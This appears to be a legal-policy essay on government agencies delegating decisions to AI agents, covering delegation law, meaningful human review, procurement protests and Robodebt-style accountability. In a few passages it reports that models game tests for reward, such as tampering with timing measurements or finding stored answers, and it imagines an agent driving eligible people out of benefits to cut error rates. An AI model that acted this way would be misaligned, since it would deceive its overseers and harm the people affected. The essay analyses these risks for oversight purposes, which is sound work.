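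Vendors also have interests, even if their models don't. Suppose a state pays its vendor a tenth of every overpayment the agent identifies. The vendor can adjust the agent to treat smaller gaps in income as suspicious, and it earns more when the agent errs in the state's favor. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the Supreme Court overturned a conviction because the mayor who tried the case was paid only when he convicted. The vendor's position is less direct because it doesn't decide each case, but its incentive is much the same. The state can address this by paying a flat fee, the kind of remedy Volokh recommends.

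A flat fee won't help when the vendor is a competitor. Suppose an agency uses an agent to score bids for a new AI system, and one of the bidders developed the agent's underlying model. The other bidders would have the same complaint as the small coal producers, even if no one had rigged the scores. The agency could use a model from a company that isn't bidding, if it can find one, or keep agents out of that decision.

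### Goals that nobody chose

Even without a biased vendor, an agent may pursue something other than what its users intended. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described models that found ways to score well on tasks with clearly specified objectives without doing the work. When asked to make a program run faster, one model interfered with how the test measured time, so the program appeared faster than it was. In other cases, models looked for the answer that the grading software had stored.

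These programming tests don't show how often an agent would behave like this in a benefits office, but they weaken the claim that a specified objective is a safeguard in itself. Suppose a state tells its agent to reduce payment errors. The agent might discover that people with three part-time jobs generate most of the errors, and start asking them for so many documents that they drop out. The error rate would fall and the state would save money, but eligible people would go without food.

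Nobody in this story has the kind of conflicting interest at issue in *Carter Coal*. The agent gains nothing, and the vendor may be as surprised as the state. The problem is closer to that in *U.S. Telecom*, where the court worried that outsiders would pursue goals inconsistent with the agency's. Coglianese and Lehr are therefore largely right that *Carter Coal*'s objection to self-interest doesn't apply to the machine itself, but this doesn't answer the objection about control.

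Human caseworkers also distort their work to meet targets. An agency can run an AI agent through the same file a thousand times with one detail changed, which a manager can't do with a caseworker. The agency may therefore detect a skewed pattern sooner in an agent than among its staff, but this helps only if somebody runs the tests and has the authority to act on the results.

In one respect, an agency has far more control over its own AI agent than the FTC has over the Horseracing Authority. Peter Ecabert, a lawyer for the horsemen's association, complained in Horse Racing Nation's *Supreme Court returns HISA cases to lower courts for review* that the FTC cannot appoint or remove the Authority's board members. An agency can rewrite its agent's instructions in an afternoon or switch the agent off. If subordination depended only on legal authority, nearly every government-run agent would qualify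 as subordinate.

*Sunshine Anthracite* called for surveillance of the boards as well as authority over them. The coal commission could read every price the boards proposed before setting prices itself. An agency whose agent closes 5,000 files a day has the same right to look at each one, but would need several hundred people to do so. Without enough reviewers, it may not know when to switch the agent off, and its power to do so would then be of little use.

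### Stopping the payment first

The horseracing dispute matters most for agents whose decisions take effect immediately. For example, the food-assistance agent might stop a recipient's payments before she appeals to a hearing officer, who would consider everything afresh. Neither appeals court has ruled on a case like this. Their cases concern federal power held by a private corporation, so they apply here only by analogy.

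Under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, the agent has already enforced the law by the time a hearing officer reviews the case, and the review can't change that. Showing that hearing officers are careful wouldn't help the state, because a recipient who gives up or agrees to repay part of the money never gets a hearing.

Under the Sixth Circuit's reasoning, the state would probably defeat a challenge to the whole program. One valid use is enough to defeat a facial challenge, and some recipients will have clear records and appeals that take only a few days. A recipient whose appeal takes four months could still challenge what happened to her. The state could also argue that it can order the agent to wait for permission at any time, but that argument would be more convincing if it had given the order.

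The Sixth Circuit's approach, which asks whether some possible use would be lawful, is reasonable for a court deciding whether to strike down an act of Congress, but it is a poor guide for an agency deciding how to set up an agent. The agency can also ask what will happen in the ordinary case, and the Fifth Circuit's opinion is more helpful for answering that.

For benefits, older due process law answers part of the question more directly. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that officials must offer a hearing before they cut off welfare, because an eligible person might otherwise have nothing to live on while waiting for one. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold the full hearing later, because those benefits didn't depend on financial need and the decisions were usually based on medical reports that the Court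 considered fairly reliable. Under *Mathews*, courts weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake, how far additional procedures would reduce that risk, and the burden those procedures would place on the government.

Food assistance is closer to *Goldberg*, since people who qualify for it need it to eat. Ending it without notice and a chance to respond would probably be unlawful whether an agent or a caseworker did it, whatever a court thought about delegation. A late fee on a fishing license is at the other extreme. If the agent charges $15 in error and the office refunds it a month later, the mistake has done little harm, and having an official check every fee in advance would be wasteful.

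Later review protects people less when an agent makes many decisions at once. Suppose a state has 20 hearing officers who can each decide five appeals a day. If an agent stops 3,000 people's benefits in one morning and all of them appeal, the last will wait 30 working days, even if nobody else appeals. The Horseracing Authority took years to issue about that many rulings. Agencies never needed to limit adverse decisions when caseworkers typed the notices, but a state could limit how many its agent makes each day to the number of appeals its hearing officers can handle.

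Delay is another simple safeguard. The agent could send the notice on Monday and leave the payments unchanged for 30 days, or until an official has decided any appeal. This would satisfy much of what the D.C. Circuit required in *Alpine*, where it was enough for the time for seeking review to run out. But a brokerage firm has lawyers to watch the deadline, while a recipient may have moved, may not read English well, or may assume that the state must be right.

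If she doesn't reply, her payments stop on the thirty-first day, and no official has looked at her file. That is probably acceptable for a $15 fee, but when she could lose her money for food, the state should not treat her silence as permission. The agent should have to pass the file to an official who can decide to keep paying.

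## When a human's approval counts as the decision

Agencies that use AI agents usually promise that a person will approve each decision, but American law has two standards for how much an approval must involve. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the case about the telephone subsidy fund, the Supreme Court (2025) thought it was enough that a private party's recommendation could not take effect without the agency's agreement, "regardless of how freely given". The Office of Federal Procurement Policy sets a much stricter standard in Policy Letter 11-01, which says that an official's approval of a contractor's draft must be meaningful. The approval is a mere "rubber stamp" if the government depends completely on the contractor's superior knowledge and can't judge the draft's merits or consider alternatives.

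If an AI agent writes 400 benefit notices and an official signs them without opening any of the files, the official's approval would probably meet the Court's standard but would certainly fail the procurement office's.

The policy letter also bars contractor work that effectively preempts an official's decision. This can happen even when the official reads everything carefully. Suppose an AI agent delivers a finished 90-page ruling on a mining permit on Thursday, and the agency must rule by Friday. The official can read every page and is free to change anything, but she has no time to work out a different answer, so the agent has in effect made the decision.

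### Why the two standards differ

If the arrangement's constitutionality depended on how hard the FCC's staff had thought, judges would have to measure their attention. The Court pointed out that the obvious measure, how often the FCC changed the private administrator's projections, is unreliable. The challengers said the FCC rarely changed them because it wasn't paying attention. Former FCC commissioners said the administrator shared its projections informally beforehand, so the arguments took place out of sight. The Court added that the reason could also be that the FCC's rules defined the administrator's task so narrowly that there was little to argue about.

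Judges have long been reluctant to examine an official's thinking. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), a dispute over stockyard fees, the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear". The Secretary of Agriculture had to consider the evidence himself, although assistants could sift it for him. When the dispute returned in 1941, the Court objected to lawyers having questioned the Secretary about how he had studied the record. Officials must therefore consider the evidence, but courts mostly presume that they have done so.

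The procurement office has no such difficulty, because it instructs managers, who can count the reviewers and set their workload before the work starts. The office also states that its letter does not interpret the Constitution. The two standards are therefore compatible, since an approval can be constitutional and still be bad management.

The management standard is the better guide for AI agents, because the constitutional standard concerns private parties and may not cover an agent that an agency runs itself. The Court's innocent explanations for easy approval also apply only partly to agents. An agent that compares a claimant's income with a fixed limit has a narrow task, and a reviewer may have little to correct. But an agent that chose which evidence to collect has done far more than arithmetic, and nobody will have discussed the case with the agent beforehand unless the office has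 arranged for that.

*Consumers' Research* is also weaker support for automatic approval than it seems. Under the FCC's rules, the rate that telephone companies pay counts as approved 14 days after the FCC announces it, unless the FCC makes further changes. The challengers argued that the administrator's figures could therefore take effect if the FCC did nothing. The Supreme Court answered that the FCC had already reviewed the projections and set the rate before the 14 days began, so the period only gave it a last chance to revise the rate. An agency that lets an AI agent's decisions take effect unless an official objects within two weeks can't rely on that reasoning, because no official has reviewed the decisions before the two weeks begin.

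### What a reviewer needs

The conditions that the Office of Federal Procurement Policy sets for relying on contractors' drafts carry over to AI. An official who reviews an AI agent's work needs time, knowledge that does not come from the agent, real alternatives, and the power to refuse.

Independent knowledge is easy to lose without noticing. In the food-assistance case, the agent's summary might read, "Payroll data shows unreported income of $1,400 a month." The sentence is accurate, and a reviewer who sees only the summary has no reason to doubt it. If she opens the payroll record, she may notice that the worker has a different middle initial and lives 200 miles away. An agency can meet this condition by showing the source records on the same screen as the recommendation, though the reviewer must still know what a bad match looks like. People learn that by working on files, and if an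 office has given all its files to an agent for five years, it may have nobody left who learned it.

Reviewers need to see alternatives because a draft decision narrows what they consider. If the screen offers "approve" and "reject", the reviewer considers whether ending the benefit is defensible. She is less likely to ask whether the office should first write to the recipient, or set up a repayment plan if there was an overpayment. The agent could list two or three lawful options with the evidence for each, but it would then choose which options she sees. It is safer for officials to write the standard list themselves.

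The power to refuse has to exist in practice as well as on paper. From 2014 until 2019, Polish job centers used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but did so in fewer than one in a hundred cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Reported reasons included a lack of time and fear of trouble with supervisors. As in *Consumers' Research*, the low figure proves little by itself, since the program might have been right. Still, an office that makes reviewers write a paragraph for every refusal but nothing for an approval will get more approvals, whatever the quality of the agent's work.

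In one respect, officials can supervise software more closely than they can supervise contractors. Federal law restricts "personal services" contracts, in which officials direct a contractor's workers much as they would their own employees. The policy letter therefore tells agencies not to contract out a function if controlling it would require that much supervision. This restriction doesn't apply to AI agents, so an agency with enough staff may inspect each search an agent runs and make it stop after every step.

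### Seventy-two seconds a file

A hypothetical benefits office has an AI agent that completes 400 files a day and one official who approves them. If she works for eight hours without a break, she has 72 seconds for each file. If 3 percent of the agent's decisions are wrong, 12 wrong decisions reach her every day. If she catches half of them, she approves the other six, or about 1,500 over a year of 250 working days.

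Reviewing a file properly might take 15 minutes. At that pace she could review 32 a day. The office would need 13 people to do her job, and it probably bought the agent to avoid employing that many.

The office could instead have her read only the decisions that cut or end somebody's benefit. Say there are 100 of these among the 400, which gives her almost five minutes for each. If errors are spread evenly, three of the 100 are wrong, and with the extra time she might catch two. On average, one person a day would then wrongly lose benefits, compared with one and a half when she skimmed everything. But all nine wrong decisions in the other 300 files would go out, so the total would rise from six to ten. That may still be better, because most of those nine would cost the state money rather than leave a family without food. But the office could no longer claim that a human decides the other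 300 cases.

A more accurate agent may make its human reviewer less reliable, because people often miss things that rarely appear. In an experiment reported in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in images resembling baggage scans. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. If the office's agent improved until only two files in 400 were wrong, the reviewer might become less alert and catch just a quarter of the errors. The review would be worse, but an average of one and a half wrong decisions would leave the office each day instead of six.

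Whether that is acceptable depends on the purpose of the review. If the review is meant only to reduce mistakes, the office can reasonably spend less on it as the agent improves. But the procurement office also wanted government action to result from officials' independent judgment, which a more accurate agent does not provide. A review by one tired official may neither reduce mistakes nor provide that judgment.

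An office can at least test how attentive its reviewers are. Airport security systems insert pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images to see whether screeners notice them. A benefits office could likewise plant a few files with known errors each week and count how many its reviewers catch, as long as it never sent out the planted decisions. This would largely solve the problem the Supreme Court identified. A high approval rate may come from a good agent or a bored reviewer, but a low catch rate on planted errors points to the reviewer or her working conditions.

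Staff cuts make all of this harder. Rudolf Rojas, the Agriculture Department official who called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" in October 2026, wanted AI tools to "do the work, and then report back to us", Will reported. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, spoke in favor of keeping humans in the loop at the same event. Reporting afterwards may well be enough for the IT tools Rojas mainly had in mind, but when an agent ends a family's food assistance, a report afterwards comes too late to prevent the harm.

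### Do people correct bad advice?

The assumption that the reviewer catches half the errors overestimates or underestimates reviewers, depending on the setting. Experimental results are mixed. Most experiments gave people a score or a recommendation, which is simpler to check than a file that an agent has completed.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) tested for automation bias, the commonly feared tendency to trust a machine's advice too much, in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made a mock personnel decision with the help of a prediction that conflicted with other information. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. There was no evidence that people followed the algorithm more readily than the expert. In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people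 followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern, perhaps because a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in Dutch childcare benefits had made them more cautious.

That result shows that officials don't trust machines more than they trust experts, but they may trust both too much. In a 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul and colleagues gave about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany AI recommendations on hiring and lending. Some came from a system that discriminated, and others from one designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

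Training may not help much. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. One group received a language model's advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and the other received advice without those errors. Average diagnostic accuracy was about 73 percent in the first group and 85 percent in the second, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The trial was small and its subjects weren't officials, but they were highly qualified and had just learned that such systems make mistakes.

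The best evidence for human review comes from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault made the county's software display wrong risk scores for some calls. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that hotline workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault, and even where overriding the recommendation required a supervisor's approval. The workers had information of their own, including what the caller had told them, so they met the condition of independent knowledge, unlike someone reading an agent's summary.

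Advice from an algorithm can also fail to improve real decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2025) analyzed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw a risk score in a randomly chosen half of nearly 1,900 cases. The scores did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's bail decisions, and replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made those decisions worse.

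*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did slightly worse (by 0.23 standard deviations) than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the person was better than the AI at the task, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Staff are therefore least likely to improve an AI agent's work when the agent outperforms them, which is a problem for agencies that plan to keep a human reviewer permanently. Review could still be useful in those cases, since a person might stop a few severe mistakes that have little effect on the average.

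*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green 2022) surveyed 41 such policies and, drawing on earlier research, argued that people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight and that the policies make flawed systems look legitimate. Green would require an agency to show that human oversight of a system works before adopting it. That seems right for AI agents, and planting errors for reviewers to catch would be one inexpensive way to produce the evidence.

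### AI in the evaluation of bids

Companies that lost federal contracts have begun to dispute whether a human really made the decision. Procurement is a useful test because, under the rules, others may prepare the evaluation but only officials may choose the winner.

US Special Operations Command told bidders in one procurement that it may use AI to summarize proposals, check whether they comply with its requirements, and highlight "areas of potential strength, weakness, or risk". Government personnel would make every final judgment. *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?*, by the law firm Burr & Forman, objects that when an agency weighs quality against price, the strengths and weaknesses are essentially the whole basis for the award. The firm represents contractors, but its point is good. If an AI tool writes the list of strengths and officials rank the bidders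 from that list, the officials have judged the list rather than the proposals, and the pre-emption rule would at least be in question.

The command could avoid much of the problem by having evaluators read the proposals and write down their own findings before they look at what the AI flagged. This would preserve their independence, though they would lose some of the time savings.

A losing bidder may not be able to tell which order the evaluators followed. According to the same notice, the system does not save the report data it generates. *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (National Law Review, 2026) warns that evaluators in other procurements may be using AI tools that the solicitation never mentions.

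The protest by Salient CRGT, a technology company, shows how a lack of information can end a claim. Salient had lost an order worth about $472 million for work on the government's computer system for vetting personnel. Among many other complaints, it alleged that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency had relied on AI instead of its evaluators. The agency attested that "human evaluators" had assessed the bids, and Salient did not respond on that point. In *Salient CRGT, Inc* (2026), decided on January 5, the Government Accountability Office treated the allegation as abandoned and dismissed it in a footnote, so it never considered how much AI assistance would have been too much.

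The contractor Trax International has more evidence in its pending lawsuit over a $450 million Army award. Trax bid about $29.4 million less than the winner, Southwest Range Services, for work at White Sands Missile Range. The Army's evaluation board assigned Trax's proposal a weakness for planning to reassign existing staff by "mirroring" the range's organizational structure. Trax replied that its proposal used the idea only once, in a different section. The Army conceded that the weakness was a mistake.

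GAO denied the protest anyway in May 2026, in a decision that doesn't mention AI (*TRAX International Corporation*). The official who chose the winner had listed the weakness when comparing the two proposals, but did not mention it when explaining why Southwest Range's was better, so GAO concluded that the weakness was not why Trax lost the contract. The phrase "harmless error", which some reports attribute to GAO, comes from the Army's brief.

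Trax sued in the Court of Federal Claims in late July, alleging that the weakness was an AI hallucination that nobody on the board had checked. According to Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army’s use of AI in contract award could increase transparency*, the Army says the official who made the final choice did not use AI. Trax says the Army refused to say whether the evaluation board did, and that the official simply adopted the board's findings. Defense One's *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* reports that the Army declined to comment. As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have ruled.

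People also misread proposals, so the mistake alone doesn't prove that the Army used AI. Even if the Army did use it, the findings that mattered may have been correct. Trax challenged several of Southwest Range's strengths, including its promise to keep all the current staff, and GAO checked the examples it discussed against the proposals and found them reasonable. The use of AI would hardly matter if the evaluation only had to be accurate, but if the rules require the official's independent judgment, it matters a great deal whether anyone read the proposals before adopting the findings.

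Ira Rushing, a lawyer quoted by Federal News Network, says agencies now have to prove that a human meaningfully reviewed the AI's output. That is more a prediction than a settled rule, but courts have a way to move toward it. *COFC Reminds Army to Sufficiently Document its Technical Evaluation* (Perry, 2026) describes a January 2026 case that didn't involve AI. The Court of Federal Claims blocked an Army order because the technical evaluation explained too little for a court to review. A judge can require adequate reasons without asking what the official was thinking, which avoids the difficulty in *Morgan*.

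However, written reasons are becoming weaker evidence of thought. Six pages justifying a rating used to be a fair sign that an evaluator had worked through the proposal, but an AI tool can now write them in seconds, in favor of either bidder. Agencies that want to prove real review will need records that are harder to produce without one: which documents the official opened, what she wrote before she saw the AI's findings, and what she changed afterwards. If the AI system doesn't save its output, the agency can't show what she changed.

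### When a score is already the decision

Two courts have considered the related question of whether a computer-generated score is only one input to a human's decision or has already settled it. They based their answers on different factors.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed the sentence of Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty to fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge had received a report with high scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. The judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores properly because the program's developer kept its method secret.

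The court upheld the sentence. It held that a judge may consider such a score, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing the scores must also warn judges about the scores' limits, for example that they rest on data about groups and that the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors. The sentencing judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the court accepted this.

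EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself such a decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a bank had refused her a loan. The agency argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the bank had made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan in almost every case.

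The Court of Justice was worried about a gap in protection. If the bank's refusal alone counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank how her score was calculated, which the bank didn't know. The rule on automated decisions would not have required SCHUFA, which did know, to tell her.

The Wisconsin court relied on the reasons the official gave, while the European court relied on what normally happens after the machine produces its result. The European approach is harder to evade. A reviewer with 72 seconds per case can add "I have considered the file and agree" to every notice, or have the agent add it, whether or not she would have reached the same decision alone. But if she approves 399 of 400 decisions every day, *SCHUFA* gives a recipient grounds to argue that the agent makes the decisions.

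The European "draws strongly" test does not separate an official who never looks at an agent's recommendations from one who checks them carefully and follows nearly all of them because they are right. The Supreme Court noticed the same weakness in *Consumers' Research*. A court could do better by considering the conditions of review along with the follow rate. If the official follows almost everything and had no time, no access to the source records or no practical way to refuse, the agent's output is the decision. However often she agrees, it is fair to call the decision hers if she had the time, the access and a practical way to refuse, and she catches most of the planted errors.

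By that standard, the official with 400 files is not deciding them. The office could hire more reviewers or let the agent complete fewer files. If the law permits automated decisions, the office could also admit that the agent makes them, and have the official spend her eight hours hearing from people who say the agent got their case wrong.

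## Accountability: who can be made to answer for the decision

An office may admit that its AI agent decides cases, but a recipient who loses her food money will still want somebody to answer for it. Accountability covers several things that a government can provide separately. The state might refund her without ever explaining the mistake, or explain it fully and discipline nobody. It has six parts:

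1. an identifiable decider, the person whose decision it legally is;
2. reasons that she can read and dispute;
3. correction by someone with the power to reverse the decision;
4. removal or discipline of whoever got it wrong;
5. personal liability, which means that a wrongdoer may have to pay damages or face prosecution;
6. a chain to elected office, so that voters can eventually replace the people in charge.

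### Officials and contractors

Different laws secure each part for federal officials, and most of these protections weaken when the work goes to a company.

| Part | Federal official | Contractor's employee |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable decider | A statute gives the power to an office, whose holder may delegate it to staff | The agency knows the company, but often not who did the work |
| Reasons | The agency must usually give brief grounds for a denial, and courts judge it by the grounds it gave at the time. The public can request its records | The agency must still give grounds, but may depend on the company for them. Public records law covers only some of the company's files |
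| Correction | Supervisors, appeal bodies and courts can reverse the decision | They can do so if the law treats the decision as the agency's |
| Removal or discipline | A supervisor can reprimand, demote or dismiss | The agency can end the contract, but only the company can discipline its staff |
| Personal liability | An official who handles a matter in which she has a financial interest may commit a crime. Lawsuits for damages face strong immunities | The main conflict-of-interest crime generally doesn't apply, but neither do some of the immunities |
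| Chain to elected office | It runs through the department head to the President | It runs through whoever manages the contract |

Contractors may sometimes be easier to hold to account than government employees. In *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997), the Supreme Court refused guards at a privately run prison the immunity from damages that state guards enjoy, so a prisoner may find it easier to sue a private guard than a state one.

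The Supreme Court recently made agency heads more directly answerable to the President. *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, overruled the precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal (Caputo, 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). Caputo reads this and other recent rulings as an effort to clarify who is responsible for what the government does. Meanwhile, agencies are adopting AI agents, which a President cannot hold responsible for their decisions.

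In *Privatization as Delegation* (2003), the law professor Gillian Metzger argued that courts should ask whether a company hired by the government acts for it in dealing with other people. If it does, in her view, the government must provide an adequate way to hold the company to constitutional limits, such as review by an agency, or the delegation is invalid. Courts usually asked instead whether the company was so closely tied to the government that the Constitution bound it directly, and often found that it wasn't. A state could therefore hire a company to run its welfare program and leave recipients with fewer protections than they would have had against the state itself.

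Metzger's test carries over to AI agents better than most tests, because it depends on how the government sets up the arrangement and hardly at all on what the delegate is. It also allows substitutes, so a state that can't discipline its agent might offer faster appeals instead.

Paul Verkuil worried more about the government's own abilities. In *Outsourcing Sovereignty* (2007), he argued that important public decisions belong to people who hold office under the Constitution and have sworn an oath to it. He also argued that an agency that outsources too much can no longer supervise the companies it hires. The same concern underlies Policy Letter 11-01's category of critical functions, and it applies equally to an office that gives its files to an AI agent and lets its experienced caseworkers go.

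### *Arthrex*: a superior who can say no

*United States v. Arthrex* (2021) concerns who must be able to answer for a final decision. Three administrative patent judges had invalidated a patent held by Arthrex, a medical device company. The Secretary of Commerce had appointed the judges, and no Senate-confirmed official could reverse them. Only their own board could grant a rehearing. The Supreme Court held that officers appointed by a department head could not make the executive branch's final decision. As a remedy, it allowed the director of the Patent and Trademark Office, a Senate-confirmed presidential appointee, to review the board's decisions and issue her own.

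The director doesn't have to review every decision, only to have the power to do so. Read literally, that would let an agency's AI agent issue any number of decisions, provided that a properly appointed officer could reverse each one. (*Arthrex* does not suggest that an agent could take the judges' place, and whether an AI system can hold an office at all is a separate problem.)

The Court's reasons support a stricter reading, because it wanted responsibility for the outcome to rest with someone who answers to the President. The patent board issues hundreds of these decisions a year, and the losing side usually has lawyers who can tell the director what went wrong. If she declines to step in, it is fair to say she let the decision stand. It would be strange to say the same of a commissioner whose AI agent closes 400,000 benefit files a year, when most of the people affected will never write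 to her.

After *Consumers' Research*, a court would probably accept an officer's power to reverse decisions as enough, even if she never used it. An agency that wanted the responsibility *Arthrex* was protecting would have to do more. It could send the officer a random sample of files each week, along with every reversal on appeal, and authorize her to suspend a class of decisions while she finds out what went wrong.

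The later history of the case shows that a formal power of review can guarantee little. When Arthrex asked for the review it had won, the director's office was vacant. The commissioner for patents, whom the Senate had not confirmed, denied the request, and a federal appeals court upheld the denial in 2022.

*Distinguishing Administrative Delegations from Constitutional Offices* (Gelblum, 2024) takes a stricter view of vacancies. It argues that civil servants may exercise even significant delegated authority because they act as agents of an officer who stays responsible and can withdraw the power at any time. This works only if a statute gives the power to an existing office and a properly appointed officer holds that office. If the office is vacant, the delegate has no officer to act for.

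An AI agent easily meets the withdrawal condition because the officer can switch it off. But it creates a new risk when she leaves, because it would go on closing files unless somebody had arranged for it to stop. Her human deputies would notice that she had gone and might ask whether they could still sign decisions.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia ran Robodebt, a debt-recovery program that used automation but no AI agent. It is still one of the most useful cases on accountability for automated decisions, because investigators have spent years working out who was responsible.

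According to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, the Department of Human Services took a person's annual income from tax office records, spread it evenly over the year's fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had declared while on benefits. This works for people with steady pay but fails badly when income varies. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 from July to December, lost her job, and then received A$500 a fortnight in benefits from January to June, correctly declaring no income. Averaged over 26 fortnights, her earnings are A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden that amount every fortnight she was on benefits. If that income would have ruled out any benefit, the calculation shows a debt of 13 payments of A$500, or A$6,500, even though she was entitled to all of it.

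The official inquiry, quoted in JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023), said the department did nothing to investigate such discrepancies before demanding explanations. People had to prove they owed nothing, for periods as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) describes debt collectors' demands and the seizure of tax refunds. Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing': robodebt victim's despair* (2026) reports that Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, had A$11,500 taken from her bank account without warning in 2017.

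*Accountability and justice*, a report by an Australian Senate committee, estimates that the program raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued 381,000 of those people for almost A$752 million. The government has since spoken of more than 500,000 victims.

Some people had their debts corrected, but this did not stop the program. Tribunal members repeatedly rejected averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the department kept using it for everyone else. It stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, about three years after heavy public criticism began.

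Accountability through elected office also worked slowly. The Labor Party promised a royal commission (a powerful public inquiry), won the 2022 election and set one up. In July 2023, the commission reported that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*, by Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek, repeats those words on the government's behalf.

Discipline followed, but much of it came too late. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times. They included two former heads of the department, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon. Campbell had resumed averaging in August 2017, when she knew or ought to have known that the debts might be inaccurate. Leon had told the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, that the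 department's legal position was "not uncertain". Neither could be sanctioned because both had left, although they must disclose the findings if they seek government work within five years. The commission recommended reprimands, fines and demotions for the four who still worked in the public service, but one retired before the sanction could apply.

In March 2026 Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission reported on six people whom the royal commission had referred to it. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* finds that two of them engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled officials who were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission did not refer either for prosecution, because key admissions they had made to it are not admissible in a criminal trial. It cleared the other four,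 including Scott Morrison, the minister who initiated the program and later became prime minister. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the commission put his failure to realize that the advice was misleading down to shortcomings in the departments.

The compensation comes from public money. On June 23, 2026, the Federal Court approved another A$475 million for victims, on top of about A$112 million paid in 2022 and the refunded debts. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments should go out between October 2026 and March 2027, and individually assessed payments should start in mid-2028, more than a decade after the program began. The government settled without admitting liability. The program has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion in total, according to the Deniliquin Pastoral Times'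 *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*.

Most of the blame for this belongs to officials, not the machine. Averaging is simple arithmetic, and officials chose to use it and then defended it. Robodebt is therefore evidence against assuming that accountability works well when people are in charge. But the investigators had people to question. They examined more than 40 witnesses and compared their answers with thousands of documents, and both corruption findings depend on what somebody knew and chose to say.

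The same error might leave far less evidence if an AI agent made it. If the department had given an agent the tax records and told it to look for overpayments, the agent might have used averaging without being told to. No Cabinet proposal would have described the method, and officials could have said truthfully that they had never heard of it. The Public Service Commissioner rejected that defense in his 2024 statement, writing that "Simply saying 'but I wasn't told' does not cut it." He was writing about human staff. If the same standard applied to agents, officials would be answerable for failing to find out what method an agent used, which is fair if they had the means to find out.

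### What is left when an AI agent decides

Removing a bad decision-maker stops them from deciding more cases, and the prospect of removal encourages others to be careful. An agency can stop bad decisions more thoroughly by removing an AI agent than by removing a caseworker, since withdrawing a faulty model removes every copy at once. But the prospect of removal largely stops encouraging care. A caseworker may check a middle initial partly because she could lose her job over it, while an agent checks it if its training and instructions lead it to.

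Caputo replies that governments need to deter officials because officials have goals of their own, such as promotion or less work. Developers try to shape a model's objectives directly, so there may be less to deter. Caputo concedes that the techniques are immature and that models can learn the wrong goals or only appear to have learned the right ones. Until developers can reliably tell whether a model has learned the right goals, an agency that delegates decisions to it is replacing deterrence, a weak but familiar safeguard, with one it can't yet verify.

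Personal liability is similar. An agent has no money and can't go to prison. A recipient who wants compensation may not mind, because the state can pay her and has more money than any caseworker. But the threat of liability then has to fall on the people who deployed the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that, after published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions, anyone who deploys one ought to foresee that kind of harm, even if they can't foresee the particular act. A responsible official would therefore have to limit the agent's authority and be able to revoke it. If courts accept this argument, an agent's unpredictability will increase an official's responsibility rather than excuse her.

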